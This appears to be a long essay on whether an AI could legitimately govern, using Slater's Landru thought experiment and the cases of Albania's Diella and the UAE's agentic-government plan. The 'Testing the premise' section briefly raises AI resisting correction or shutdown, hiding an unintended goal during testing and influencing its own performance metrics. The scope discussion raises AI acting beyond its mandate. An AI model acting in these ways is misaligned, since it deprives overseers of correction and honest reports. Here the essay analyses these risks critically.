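In both invented offers, people had to give up a language or a legal safeguard to get the AI's help. Suppose instead that they gave up only making the decisions themselves. In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) imagines an AI called Landru, after a computer that runs a society in *Star Trek*. It learns what people want from sources such as surveys and social media, and drafts laws that most people think are far better than the politicians' own. The politicians start copying them. Then one politician ignores Landru's advice, with bad results, and the outraged citizens vote in a referendum to put all of Landru's future decisions into effect automatically.

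If Landru reliably finds the policies that best serve the common good, it has the skill to govern, but it may still lack legitimacy, the right to make binding decisions for others. Philosophers call rule by those most likely to decide correctly epistocracy, and Plato's philosopher-kings are the classic example. Landru's rule is also an extreme case of algocracy, government in which algorithms make or closely shape public decisions.

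### The case for obeying

The best argument for Landru comes from the Israeli legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks how anyone could justify subjecting one person's will to another's, and answers that authority is a service to the people under it. Applied to Landru, the argument has five steps.

1. People have reasons to act in certain ways whether or not anyone orders them to. They should avoid spreading disease, for example, and pay a fair share of what their society needs.
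2. Left to themselves, they often get this wrong. Few people can work out which chemicals will harm a river, or what a fair share of tax would be.
3. They would act on these reasons better by following Landru's rules than by following their own judgment.
4. When that is true of a ruler, the ruler has authority. Raz called this the normal justification thesis.
5. So Landru has authority over them, and they have a duty to obey it.

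Raz also held that a legitimate rule replaces a person's own judgment on the matter rather than being weighed alongside it. To see why, suppose a parliament faces 100 yes-or-no decisions and would get 60 right, while Landru would get 90 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 42 of the decisions, and Landru will be right in 36 of those. A parliament that follows Landru only when it already agrees still gets only 60 right. To reach 90, it has to defer every time they disagree. It can beat 90 only if it overrules Landru in some of the disagreements and is right in more than half of those.

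Raz limited the argument in two ways. It applies only where deciding correctly matters more than deciding for oneself, so Landru would have no authority over whom people marry, however good its matches. People must also be able to know that the ruler passes the test. Placani, who criticises this condition, explains it in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* as a demand for reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that people can meet it by checking a ruler's track record, without following the ruler's reasoning.

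Another objection is that the test leaves out how a ruler came to power. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* that Raz's thesis does not capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate. On a simple reading of the thesis, a fairly elected parliament that passed decent laws would lose its authority as soon as a better legislator became available, whereas most people think that being fairly elected itself gives a parliament some claim to govern.

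Whether an AI has a right to govern also depends on what that right includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes being justified in making and enforcing rules, having the power to create duties by making them, and having a full right to rule, which means that people owe those duties to the ruler. Raz's argument supports the power to create duties. The full right fits Landru badly, because someone who evades its taxes wrongs the other taxpayers but hardly wrongs the software. If anyone has a full right to govern through Landru, it is presumably the people who set it up.

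### Experts and bosses

Most critics attack step 4. The mistake is to assume that superior knowledge by itself gives someone the right to command. Rost reports the American philosopher David Estlund's name for it as the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor's diagnosis gives you a reason to believe that you have diabetes, but it doesn't entitle her to control what you eat.

Estlund argues against a position that Danaher lays out in steps in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). The argument is that some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produced them, and that some people can tell better than others which these are. Putting those people in charge would make good outcomes more likely, and so make the government more legitimate. Estlund grants that some people know better, but denies that this gives them authority, because a government owes the people it coerces a justification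 that they can understand and accept, and because they may reasonably distrust any group that claims to be wise. In Slater's story, most people agree that Landru's laws are better, which removes much of the distrust but does not provide the justification Estlund requires.

The doctor example makes the objection look simpler than it is. A diabetic who ignores advice mainly harms herself, whereas voters who choose a bad health policy may kill other people. Estlund (2019) takes up this difficulty in *Epistocratic Paternalism*. Adults normally have a right to make their own mistakes, but children often don't, because a parent can be so much more competent than a child that interfering is justified. If a gap in competence can override the right against paternalism, Estlund asks, why couldn't a large enough one override the right to an equal say in government? People who value democracy for its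 own sake need an answer as much as people who value it for its results. Estlund thinks there may well be one, but he doesn't offer it in the paper.

His account of paternalism suggests part of an answer. Nobody may overrule a fairly competent adult just by being more competent. The person overruled must also fall below some threshold of competence. By analogy, Landru would need to show that elected governments do badly, not merely that it does better. A parliament that gets 60 decisions out of 100 right might be above or below the threshold, depending on how serious the other 40 are. It would have a better claim to stay in charge if it kept making cycle lanes too narrow than if it kept letting famines happen.

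Estlund also describes democratic equality. Citizens of a democracy are subject to other people's power, since most of the votes that decide the law belong to somebody else, but no one has legal power over another person who lacks the same power over them. This would still hold between citizens under Landru. No one would have more votes, or more influence over ministers, than anyone else, which is better than most democracies manage. The inequality would be between all the citizens and a machine. If unequal power is wrong because it makes some people the superiors of others, Landru may avoid that wrong completely so long as nobody controls it, but a real system would have owners and engineers.

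### Decisions that nobody can follow

Danaher accepts that algorithms may govern well, but he worries about what happens to the people they govern. He separates two complaints. One is about privacy, that governments and companies collect data in secret. The other, which he thinks is at least as serious, is that people can't understand how the system reaches its decisions.

Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as an illustration. People used to shelve books with books and kettles with kettles, so anyone could learn where things were. Amazon's algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, which wastes less and works faster, but no worker can find anything unless the algorithm plots a route. Danaher fears that government could change in the same way. Legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces their chances to do either,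 which threatens legitimacy even when each increase in reliance improves the results.

Danaher thinks that if a government is to treat its citizens as moral equals, they must be able to examine and challenge the factors that count against them, though they need not follow every line of code. On this view, a taxpayer understands too little if she knows that a program picks out likely tax evaders but not what makes it pick her. This kind of scrutiny is difficult because companies protect their code as a trade secret, programs that learn from data often work by rules that nobody wrote, and each new program interacts with many older ones.

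Danaher does not conclude that governments should get rid of the algorithms, because he judges a procedure by its results as well as by how it treats people, and thinks algorithms may improve both. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has argued, for example, that automated profiling could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, though Danaher notes that programmers can build the same bias into the code. He therefore weighs the loss of understanding against the possible gains, and looks for ways to reduce that loss.

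None of the four remedies Danaher considers is enough alone. Human reviewers could check each decision, but only experts could do this, and everyone else would depend on them. Drugs or implants might make people cleverer, though probably not clever enough to follow a system that sorts billions of data points. Citizens could record what officials do, but recordings don't explain an algorithm. Each citizen could also have an AI assistant to interpret the government's AI. This is the most practical of the four today, but somebody else has to build the assistant. Danaher also warns that in chess, the people who did best when partnered with a computer were often those most willing to defer to it.

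A defender of Landru could reply that an AI able to govern a country should also be able to explain itself. Whether it could depends on whether its reasoning is opaque or incomprehensible, a distinction Rost draws. Reasoning is opaque when we lack the tools to see it, which better research might fix. It is incomprehensible when people couldn't follow it even with full access. A judge's 200-page opinion is hard to read, but a diligent reader can follow it because she thinks much as the judge does. If Landru governs better because it performs mental operations that people can't, any explanation they can follow leaves out some of what makes it better.

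But people may not need to follow those operations. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that the usual ways of explaining algorithms, such as publishing their workings or telling a person what would have changed her result, leave people dependent on experts. She proposes explaining how the whole system distributes benefits and burdens, and justifying it by standards that citizens have set politically. Citizens could then object that Landru closes too many rural clinics, even if they didn't know how it chose them. That would give them much of what Danaher wants, though a patient whose own clinic closed might still want to know why.

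Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, disputes the basis of Danaher's argument, holding that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of rulers' duties and the public's rights. An official who refuses someone a pension without giving reasons, for instance, fails in a duty to that person and deprives them of the chance to contest the refusal. But an algorithm does not seem to have duties of this kind. Volkov concludes that the standards for human rulers apply with less force to algorithms, and that critics of algocracy need new grounds for calling it illegitimate.

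Volkov is probably right that opacity matters because of the duties and rights behind it, but those duties don't necessarily vanish when a machine decides. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that the people who design, deploy and use an automated system hold its power, and that this power needs justifying whenever automation creates a new relation of power. On that view, a minister who owes a pensioner reasons for a decision still owes them when software makes it. Volkov's argument is stronger against a Landru that no minister supervises, but even then people would have to collect the taxes and run the prisons.

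### A benevolent master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. You are dominated if you are subject to a power that could interfere with you at will, even if it never does. The traditional example is a slave with a kind master, who lives well only as long as the master stays kind. Rost argues that, by this standard, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent ruler dominates its subjects if they can't effectively contest what it does.

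Landru's defenders can call the comparison unfair, because a kind master might turn cruel, whereas Landru is assumed always to serve the common good. If its design leaves it no other option, it hardly interferes at will, and living under it might be more like living under a good constitution than under a master. But if anyone can alter the design, citizens are at that person's mercy, however well Landru behaves. If nobody can, citizens have no way to correct Landru if the assumption is false. Pettit would add that citizens need an equal share of control over whoever governs them, so a guarantee they can't enforce would not satisfy him.

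Even so, domination is one evil among several. The health system in the first invented offer would have saved 400 people a year, and it is not obvious that those people should die so that the rest can avoid a master who would never have harmed them. Pettit's objection is more persuasive when citizens can avoid domination and still get most of the benefit by keeping the power to overrule or replace the system. Rost doubts that this is possible if the system is far more capable than they are. People can restrain a dominating human institution by narrowing its mandate or dismissing its officials, but changing the rules does not reduce a gap in ability.

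### What a people does for itself

Donahue (2025) argues in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* that the most popular objections to epistocracy fail when the ruler is an AI. This is plausible for two common objections, that an educated elite would look after its own class and that people would have to treat their neighbours as their betters. An AI belongs to no class, and obeying it does not mean deferring to a neighbour. It could still absorb a class's prejudices from its training data, but the thought experiment assumes that it has not.

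Donahue thinks one objection survives, which he calls the Collective Moral Achievement Objection, and that it applies to every form of epistocracy. The objection is that a people, as distinct from the individuals in it, needs opportunities to build a record of meaningful moral achievement, and rule by whoever decides best does not provide enough of them. If a country abolishes slavery after decades of petitions, sermons and lost votes, its people have done something together that they can be proud of. Under Landru, abolition would have come sooner, but the people would only have complied with it.

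The example also shows the weakness of the objection, since the slaves would have preferred Landru. A people can only have moral achievements if it is also able to fail, and when it fails, those with the least say often suffer most. Collective achievement therefore seems too weak a reason to tolerate grave injustice for long. It counts for more when the stakes are lower or when reasonable people disagree, as they might about how to look after the old or what to teach in history lessons. Citizens who left such matters to Landru would lose a good deal, and policy might improve only slightly.

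Slater's own objection is similar. An assistant who orders new office furniture without asking has wronged his employer, even if she was about to ask him to order exactly that. If she has told him to decide everything himself, he does her no wrong, but something is still missing because the decisions are no longer hers. Likewise, Landru's laws may be the ones that fully informed citizens would choose, but the citizens have not chosen them, so their consent to the laws is again hypothetical rather than actual. The referendum settles who decides, but it does not make the later decisions the people's own.

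The complaint also applies to some human institutions. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero has proposed replacing elected parliaments with single-issue legislatures, each of about 300 citizens chosen by lot, partly because lobbyists would find them harder to buy. Slater argues that if good laws and responsiveness to public opinion were all that mattered, the case for these legislatures would also be a case for Landru. He thinks both take authorisation away from the public. His remedy is to let an AI draft policies and let the community approve them, perhaps by a vote, provided someone can explain them to the voters. That would work for a few large laws a year, but with hundreds, voters would probably approve whatever the AI sent them, as the politicians in his story did with Landru.

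### Five social contracts

In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) assess AI in government today against five philosophers' accounts of when political authority is justified. They treat AI as a means by which people exercise power, not as a ruler itself. For each philosopher, they ask what makes authority legitimate in its procedures, in its moral content and in the eyes of the people under it, and what role explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent play. They find that the current use of AI in government falls short on all five accounts.

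| Philosopher | Basis of legitimate authority | Where AI in government falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Hobbes | A sovereign able to keep the peace | Nobody clearly answers for the decisions |
| John Locke | Protection of natural rights, with consent that people can withdraw | People can't opt out of automated tax or welfare systems |
| Jean-Jacques Rousseau | Laws that citizens make together for the common good | Citizens neither know the rules nor help to write them |
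| John Rawls | Fair institutions, justified by reasons that everyone can accept | Hidden bias can disadvantage some groups, and few people can check for it |
| Robert Nozick | Respect for individual rights and voluntary agreements | People have no practical alternative to the system |

This comparison of ideas shows what kinds of fault to look for, but not how common they are in working systems. It also helps in assessing Landru. An AI that governed perfectly would close some of these gaps by protecting rights and treating groups fairly. Hobbes might well accept it if it kept the peace. But better performance would not mean that citizens made their own laws, as Rousseau requires, or let them refuse to take part, as Nozick would want. Nozick also denied that anyone may impose an arrangement on people just because they would agree to it under imagined conditions.

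Chung and Schiff conclude that no single theory is adequate, so they combine elements of all five. Each public AI system would have a named, legally accountable authority. Officials could reverse decisions that affect rights, citizens would help design the system, auditors would test it for fairness, and people would keep a practical alternative to using it. The combination is sensible, but an AI that plans a whole health service can't easily satisfy both Rousseau, who wants laws that bind everyone because everyone made them, and Nozick, who wants people to be able to stay out.

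They also suggest measuring legitimacy by regularly surveying the people affected about whether they find a system fair and accountable. Stone and Mittelstadt warn against relying on this. Enron and Volkswagen had fine reputations until their misconduct came out, and people tend to stop questioning institutions they deal with every day. Surveys can still be useful, because widespread distrust is a reason to investigate a system. But widespread trust, like the majority in Landru's referendum, doesn't prove that the system has the right to rule.

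### Lending power and taking it back

Few governments would hand everything to Landru. A more likely proposal is for a parliament to delegate one area to an AI and keep the right to take it back, as democracies already do with unelected officials.

Many parliaments let a central bank set interest rates because politicians are tempted to boost the economy before an election and let prices rise afterwards. Rost describes three checks that hold such banks to account. The banks publish the minutes of their meetings, their leaders have to answer questions from legislators, and politicians decide whom to appoint next. If one check is weak, the others can still work. A secretive bank may face tough questioning, and a governor who talks his way through the hearing may still lose his job. All three checks depend on legislators being able to judge how well the bank is doing, which they can do because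 they have economists on their staff and anyone can compare inflation with the target. Rost argues that if an AI were far more capable than its overseers, the checks would fail together. Legislators wouldn't understand its published reasoning, couldn't assess its answers and wouldn't know when to replace it.

Parliaments can overrule central banks but often can't overrule courts, at least on the constitution. Courts make up for this by giving reasons that other lawyers can criticize and a higher court can reject. They have also had to decide how much authority to give an algorithm. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime, but not to let it determine a sentence. The court also required warnings about the program's limits. The developer kept the program's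 workings secret, but judges could still form their own view of the offender. Rost questions whether advice would remain advice if it came from a system much more capable than the judge. The earlier arithmetic supports this doubt, since a judge who knew that such a system was right in 36 out of 42 disagreements would find it hard to justify ignoring it.

Most objections to Landru weaken when the AI's delegated powers are narrow and people can revoke them. Raz's argument fits such an arrangement better than total rule, because it justifies authority only on matters where following the authority helps. The expert no longer has to be the boss either, since its authority comes from a parliament that remains in charge. Danaher's demand for understanding is easier to meet if the parliament sets a target citizens can check, such as a maximum waiting time for surgery. In light of Donahue's objection,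 a society might delegate tasks with an agreed aim, such as scheduling operating theatres, and leave moral arguments to the public. Pettit's objection loses its force only if people can actually take the power back.

Rost considers an AI with a limited mandate that would need regular renewal and that human institutions could override. He tests it for legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, domination, limits on scope and resilience when something fails. The AI fails four of these six tests for reasons that better technology alone would not remove. Rost thinks better institutions might solve the problems of scope and resilience, for instance with independent judges of the mandate's boundaries and several AI systems that check one another. The problems of legitimacy and domination would need new political theory.

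One can object that the tests are circular, because they come from theories that assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable understanding, so an AI defined as far superior was bound to fail. Rost replies that the tests are not rigged, since they give mixed results for existing institutions. But that does not show that a superior AI ought to meet standards made for human rulers. Rost partly concedes this by saying that each failure may reveal a limit of the theory as well as a fault in the AI. The analysis does establish that familiar safeguards rely on overseers who can judge the work, so anyone who proposes an AI regulator should have to say who its overseers would be.

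The limit on scope may also weaken gradually. Parliaments that see an AI do well in one area will be tempted to give it another. In a crisis, it may act beyond its mandate and receive approval afterwards because the action worked. Public problems also overlap, so a system in charge of hospitals has a reason to deal with housing too. Each extension can be democratic and sensible, as each of the ten small reforms was, but together they leave parliament with little to do. The European Union guards against this kind of drift by letting national parliaments object when its institutions take on too much. In 2012, twelve of them objected to a draft law on the right to strike, and the Commission withdrew it. But the objections weren't binding, and the Commission said it had withdrawn the draft for lack of support among governments.

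Ancient Rome set a firmer limit by giving emergency dictators full powers for no more than six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, won his war and resigned after sixteen days. According to Rost, the arrangement worked because the dictator's advantage over other people was modest and his peers could punish him for staying on. A parliament could copy the time limit by having an AI's mandate lapse unless members vote to renew it. It would also need to keep enough trained staff to run the service without the AI, and to let them do so occasionally. Otherwise the right to revoke the mandate would be lost, like the appeals office in the first invented offer, which no later law could quickly restore.

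### Testing the premise

The argument so far assumes that Landru reliably finds the policies that best serve the common good, but people disagree about what the common good is. A Landru that maximised total welfare might let a small language die out, while one that protected a shared way of life might keep the language going even if jobs or health suffered. More intelligence would help Landru predict these effects, but somebody would still have to decide which matter more before it made its first law. Citizens would have as much claim to a say in that decision as they have in any election.

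It is also unclear how anyone could check that Landru governs best. Raz's argument relies on Landru's track record, and judging that record means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Rost points out that a very capable ruler changes so much that this comparison becomes extremely difficult, and that it could influence the statistics people use to judge it. Choosing better statistics might take the same superior understanding that made people want the ruler. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has argued that large and varied groups of people reason better together than any individual expert, but nobody knows whether they would also reason better than a mind very unlike a human one.

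Finally, Landru would have to pursue the goals that people gave it, and developers can't yet ensure this. According to Rost, it was still an open question in April 2026 whether anyone could build a system that accepts correction and shutdown even when it is capable enough to resist them. Researchers could identify individual features inside commercial models but could not explain whole decisions, and weaker supervisors could only partly oversee stronger systems. An AI may also learn a goal its developers didn't intend, behave well during testing, and pursue that goal once in use. The voters in Slater's referendum had years of good laws as evidence, but an AI with a hidden goal could have written the same laws.

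## AI in government in Albania and the United Arab Emirates

Albania and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have announced steps toward government by AI, though no government has handed its powers to anything like Landru. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister gave an AI system the title of minister and promised that it would end corruption in state contracts. In April 2026, the UAE announced that half of its federal government would run on AI agents within two years. These programs carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. Albania has an elected parliament and a fierce opposition. The UAE is a federation of seven monarchies with an unelected government, and most of its residents are foreigners.

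### How a chatbot became a minister

Diella, whose name means "sun" in Albanian, started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state website for official documents and services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In May, the governing Socialist Party won a fourth term with 83 of the 140 seats in parliament, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. In September, the party's leader, Edi Rama, announced that Diella would join his new cabinet and take charge of public procurement, which includes choosing the firms that build roads and supply hospitals.

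The president issued a decree appointing Rama on 12 September and another appointing the cabinet on 15 September. Both decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" called Diella, but neither put Diella in the cabinet. Parliament approved the cabinet on 18 September. During the session, two large screens showed a recorded video in which Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress, promised decisions free of favouritism, nepotism and corruption.

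Rama has given conflicting accounts of whether Diella would replace the officials who award state contracts or assist them. Dawn's *‘Minister’ generated by AI addresses Albania’s legislature* (2025) reports his promise that the AI would take all decisions on public tenders, in which firms bid for these contracts, and make the tenders "100 per cent corruption-free". In El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate*, he says that the government is not delegating final decisions and wants Diella only to process data and give quick answers.

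Only the second has any support in law, and a year later Diella was still not doing it. Diella has no staff, budget or building of its own, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). In September 2026, journalists from the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found its role in tenders still unclear. The head of the Public Procurement Agency told them the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished drafting the technical specifications. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, called Diella a standard electronic service with a human face and a name.

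### Who answers for an error

The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella, the new minister, made a mistake or helped a fraudster, and suggested it would be the programmer. Thirty-nine Democratic Party deputies then asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that mention Diella. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and had given Rama responsibilities that appear in neither the constitution nor any law.

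The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports two procedural grounds. The decrees concerned only Rama and laid down no general rule, so the court could not review them in the abstract. The deputies also could not bring a dispute about the division of powers, because they had not shown that anyone had interfered with their own powers.

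The majority also explained that Diella is a data-processing platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and that the president had not appointed it to the cabinet. In effect, the government won because Diella is not legally a minister. Two dissenting judges thought the court should have ruled on the substance, since a minister has to be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility. They did not accept that calling Diella a minister was just a matter of image.

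The court also set conditions for any use of AI by Albanian officials, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). Using a technical system cannot create, transfer or replace a power that the law gives to an official. Its use must have a clear and predictable legal basis, especially where the results affect people's rights. Humans must supervise the system and be able to suspend it if someone may have tampered with the data. Whoever holds the legal power remains responsible for what the system does. Because the court dismissed the case without ruling on its merits, it is less certain how strictly these conditions bind the government. One judge who agreed with the outcome objected that the majority had gone beyond what the deputies asked, and warned that this could make it harder to bring the same questions to court later.

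Suppose that Diella misreads a builder's tax certificate and excludes the cheapest bid for a new school. Under the court's reasoning, the official running the tender is responsible, as if she had misread the certificate herself. This answers the opposition's question in law, but it works less well in practice if the official has 300 tenders to handle and cannot see why Diella rejected the bid. She will probably confirm most of Diella's output and take the blame when it is wrong. The American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

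The builder cares less about whom to blame than about getting his bid back into the competition. To do that, he needs to learn why he was excluded, and he needs someone with the power to reverse the decision before another firm starts building. This is the safeguard most at risk in Albania. Rama seems to have recognised the problem. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that he said in November 2026 that losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process by hand. If the government keeps that promise, bidders might see more of the tender process than they do now.

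### The agency behind Diella

On 16 December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors made public an investigation into AKSHI, the agency that built and runs Diella. They accuse its director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy of rigging tenders for a criminal group, which won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. A court placed both women under house arrest. According to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which summarises an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, the alleged bribes included wine boxes full of cash, and the authorities have ordered the seizure of more than 40 million euros in assets.

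As of that investigation, in August 2026, no court had convicted anyone. Prosecutors do not suspect wrongdoing in the work on Diella itself, and nothing suggests that anyone has used the platform to commit a crime. But the case weakens the argument that a machine is honest because it has no relatives or friends, since the people who run it have both. Whoever maintains a system that scores bids can change the scoring or the data. Erjon Curraj, an expert on digital government, told the OCCRP that the main question is who controls the data and who guarantees its integrity.

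In August 2025, a few weeks before Diella's promotion, men in a car with a police siren seized the technology entrepreneur Gerond Meçe. By his account, they put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his company's complaints against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Prosecutors suspect that the group profiting from the tenders organised the kidnapping. If they are right, the complaints were a serious obstacle to the fraud, and an AI that scored the bids perfectly would not have protected Meçe's right to make them.

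An impartial AI system would not necessarily have stopped the fraud either, because officials can rig a tender before any bids arrive. Suppose a ministry needs 5,000 laptops and an official writes the requirements so that only his cousin's model meets them. The system would apply those requirements to every bid and award the contract to the cousin. To catch the official, it would have to compare the requirements with those of similar tenders and flag any unusual ones, and someone independent of the ministry would have to act on the warning.

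Human institutions have so far done more than AI against corruption in Albania. The special prosecutors, who have led anti-corruption work since 2019, also charged the deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, with breaking the rules on equal treatment in tenders. A court suspended her from office, and in February 2026 the Constitutional Court split four to four on Rama's challenge, which left the suspension in force. Rama objected that no democratic country removes ministers this way before a trial, according to 24 Chasa's *Конституционният съд на Албания потвърди отстраняването на вицепремиера Балуку*. He may have a point about due process, but his government would be more convincing in asking the public to trust its new safeguard against corruption if it were not also fighting the existing institutions.

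### When AI will enter Albanian procurement

Sources differ on when the system will start work. The headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026), published by the Albanian broadcaster on 7 October 2026, has the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, saying that AI would come into use in procurement "within the autumn". The government's notice, Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* (2026), gives her target as the autumn of the following year, which would be 2027.

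The later date is much more plausible. NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Rama had already said Albania should complete AI-based procurement by 2027, and had linked this to the country's bid to join the European Union. On 11 November 2026 he still described procurement run wholly by AI as an aim. Later that month he presented a new model of centralised purchasing, starting with the next year's budget. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and that Diella would keep a file on each business so that firms would not have to collect the same papers for every bid. A second system, called Gjoni, would "soon" join Diella.

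By the end of November 2026, Albania had an AI assistant for its public website and a plan for AI in procurement. The government had not shown that Diella had reduced corruption, cost or delay in tenders.

### The Emirati plan

In early 2026, Diella won a prize at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. Mesazhi's *Ministrja virtuale Diella vlerësohet me çmim në Emiratet e Bashkuara Arabe* reports that the award was for innovative models of government. A couple of months later, the United Arab Emirates announced a far larger project of its own.

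On 23 April, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the UAE and ruler of Dubai, said that half of federal government sectors and services would move within two years to AI agents "for autonomous execution and decision-making". The government will judge ministers and agency heads partly on how fast they make the change, according to the state news agency WAM's *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026). In May the Cabinet approved a first list of services for citizens, residents and businesses, along with training for 80,000 federal employees. It also made each minister or agency head responsible for the transition in their own organisation, according to Zawya's *UAE to use Agentic AI in 50% of government operations*. Officials showed the first agents at a retreat in Abu Dhabi attended by more than 400 ministers and senior officials.

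The Cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November, along with FedAI, a shared platform on which federal agencies will build and run their agents. Agencies can share working systems through it, so one need not pay for something another already has. Seventeen companies and other partners had joined by 27 November. The public will mostly use the agents through Mira, an assistant due in March 2027 that will first handle work permits, passports, health care and education.

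In April 2025 the UAE Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would use AI to help draft legislation and suggest changes to existing laws by tracking their effects. The government said this could make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster. In September 2026 it added the Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 AI assistants (The National, *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE*, 2026). They analyse a proposed law or policy, estimate its impact, compare it with practice abroad and with past Cabinet decisions, and give ministers a final recommendation. After the ministers decide, the assistants monitor how officials carry out the decision.

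Ministers still make the laws, at least formally. But if related AI systems help to draft a law, assess the draft and report on the law's effects, the same mistake could survive all three stages. For example, a draft might pay injury benefits only by bank transfer, on the false assumption that every worker has a bank account. The assessment system might approve this rule, and the monitoring system might then count the low number of claims as a success. A minister would have a better chance of catching the mistake if she also heard from people outside the system, such as doctors who treat injured workers.

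### Decisions left to people, and appeals

The UAE government has not announced which decisions agents may make alone, so it is unclear which decisions about individuals will remain with officials. Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* quotes Manish Ranjan, an analyst at the research firm IDC, who recommends sorting decisions into those that a government can fully automate, those that need human review and those that people must lead. Renewing a passport for someone whose details have not changed could go in the first group. Refusing a work permit probably belongs in the second, and taking away someone's right to live in the country in the third.

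The announcements of the plan do not include a special route of appeal against an agent's decision or a right to have a person reconsider it. The UAE's constitution gives federal courts jurisdiction over administrative disputes between the state and individuals, so someone refused a permit can in principle sue. In practice, she would need to know why the agent refused her, and a foreign worker without a valid permit might have to leave the country before a court heard her case. Most people would find a right to quick review by an official more valuable than a right to sue. The first invented offer required patients to give up that right to review. The UAE has not abolished it, but people could lose it by default if the government redesigns half its services for autonomous agents and the officials who used to reconsider cases move to other work.

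In May 2026 the UAE Cabinet approved the drafting of a federal law on AI in health care. Khaleej Times' *'UAE Government 4.0'* (2026) describes the law as a single framework for developing, licensing and using medical AI. A similar law for work permits and benefits could specify who reviews a refusal and how quickly.

### Targets and results

According to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), the strategy aims to convert 50 percent of operations, services and procedures, cut the time they take by at least half, and improve the quality and accuracy of the government's output by 90 percent. The government offers 1,633 digital services, so it could meet the first target by converting 817 little-used ones if it counts services, or a few dozen that handle most of the cases if it counts cases. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer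 at the Emirati company Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly that 50 percent is achievable if it means AI-assisted services, particularly simple ones with many users. Problems of trust and accountability make fully autonomous decisions in complex matters harder.

The accuracy target is also hard to interpret. An office that decides 95 cases in 100 correctly cannot become 90 percent more accurate, but it could make 90 percent fewer errors, which would leave one wrong decision in 200. The government handled 308 million digital transactions in the past year. If agents handled half that number, one error in 200 would still mean about 770,000 errors a year. Most might be trivial, such as a misspelled street, but if one in a hundred caused somebody to lose a job or miss a treatment, 7,700 people would be affected. The missing appeal route therefore matters even if the agents outperform the officials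 they replace.

The government has not published results for the agents themselves alongside these targets. It reports 92 percent customer satisfaction with its priority services, but this figure comes from a review of its digital services in general, and people who are satisfied with a website may not be satisfied with an agent that refuses them a permit. To show a benefit, the government would have to publish waiting times and error rates from before and after the change, and how many decisions people successfully challenged. It promises to assess the project's performance and impact as it expands, but it is also judging ministers on speed of adoption, which gives them little reason to report when adoption goes badly.

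### The case for both projects

Defenders of these projects can fairly reply that critics compare AI with an ideal civil service that neither country has. Corruption and delay also do harm, and nobody asked citizens to consent to them. When Rama took office for his fourth term, Albania ranked 80th of 180 countries in Transparency International's corruption index. Rama calls it a "country of cousins", where everyone knows someone and impartial dealings are difficult. The charges against Balluku concern 11 tenders worth 1.1 billion euros, according to an opposition leader. If favouritism had raised those prices by 5 percent, taxpayers would have overpaid by more than 50 million euros, or about 23 euros for each of Albania's 2.3 million residents. On Olson's reasoning, few taxpayers will organise against a cost spread so widely.

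Andi Hoxhaj, a specialist in Balkan law at King's College London, thinks people should judge Diella by its narrower purpose of detecting irregularities and checking whether bidders meet the requirements. He told El País that it was too early for a proper assessment. This seems reasonable, since the system has barely begun. A program that checked every bid in the country for forged certificates or suspiciously similar prices could find problems that no team of inspectors has time to look for, without deciding who wins.

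Reducing delay is the stronger part of the Emirati case. If AI agents saved people five minutes on each of 308 million transactions, the total would be almost 26 million hours a year. Foreign residents would receive much of this benefit because they need permits that citizens do not. Sheikh Mohammed has also promised that people will be able to speak to Mira in their own language. If Mira works well in Nepali, a Nepali builder who now pays someone to fill in his forms could deal with the government in his own language, so AI would expand his use of it rather than require him to sacrifice it. Ranjan warns that bias is a particular concern in such a multilingual population and says the government should keep auditing its systems after they go into use.

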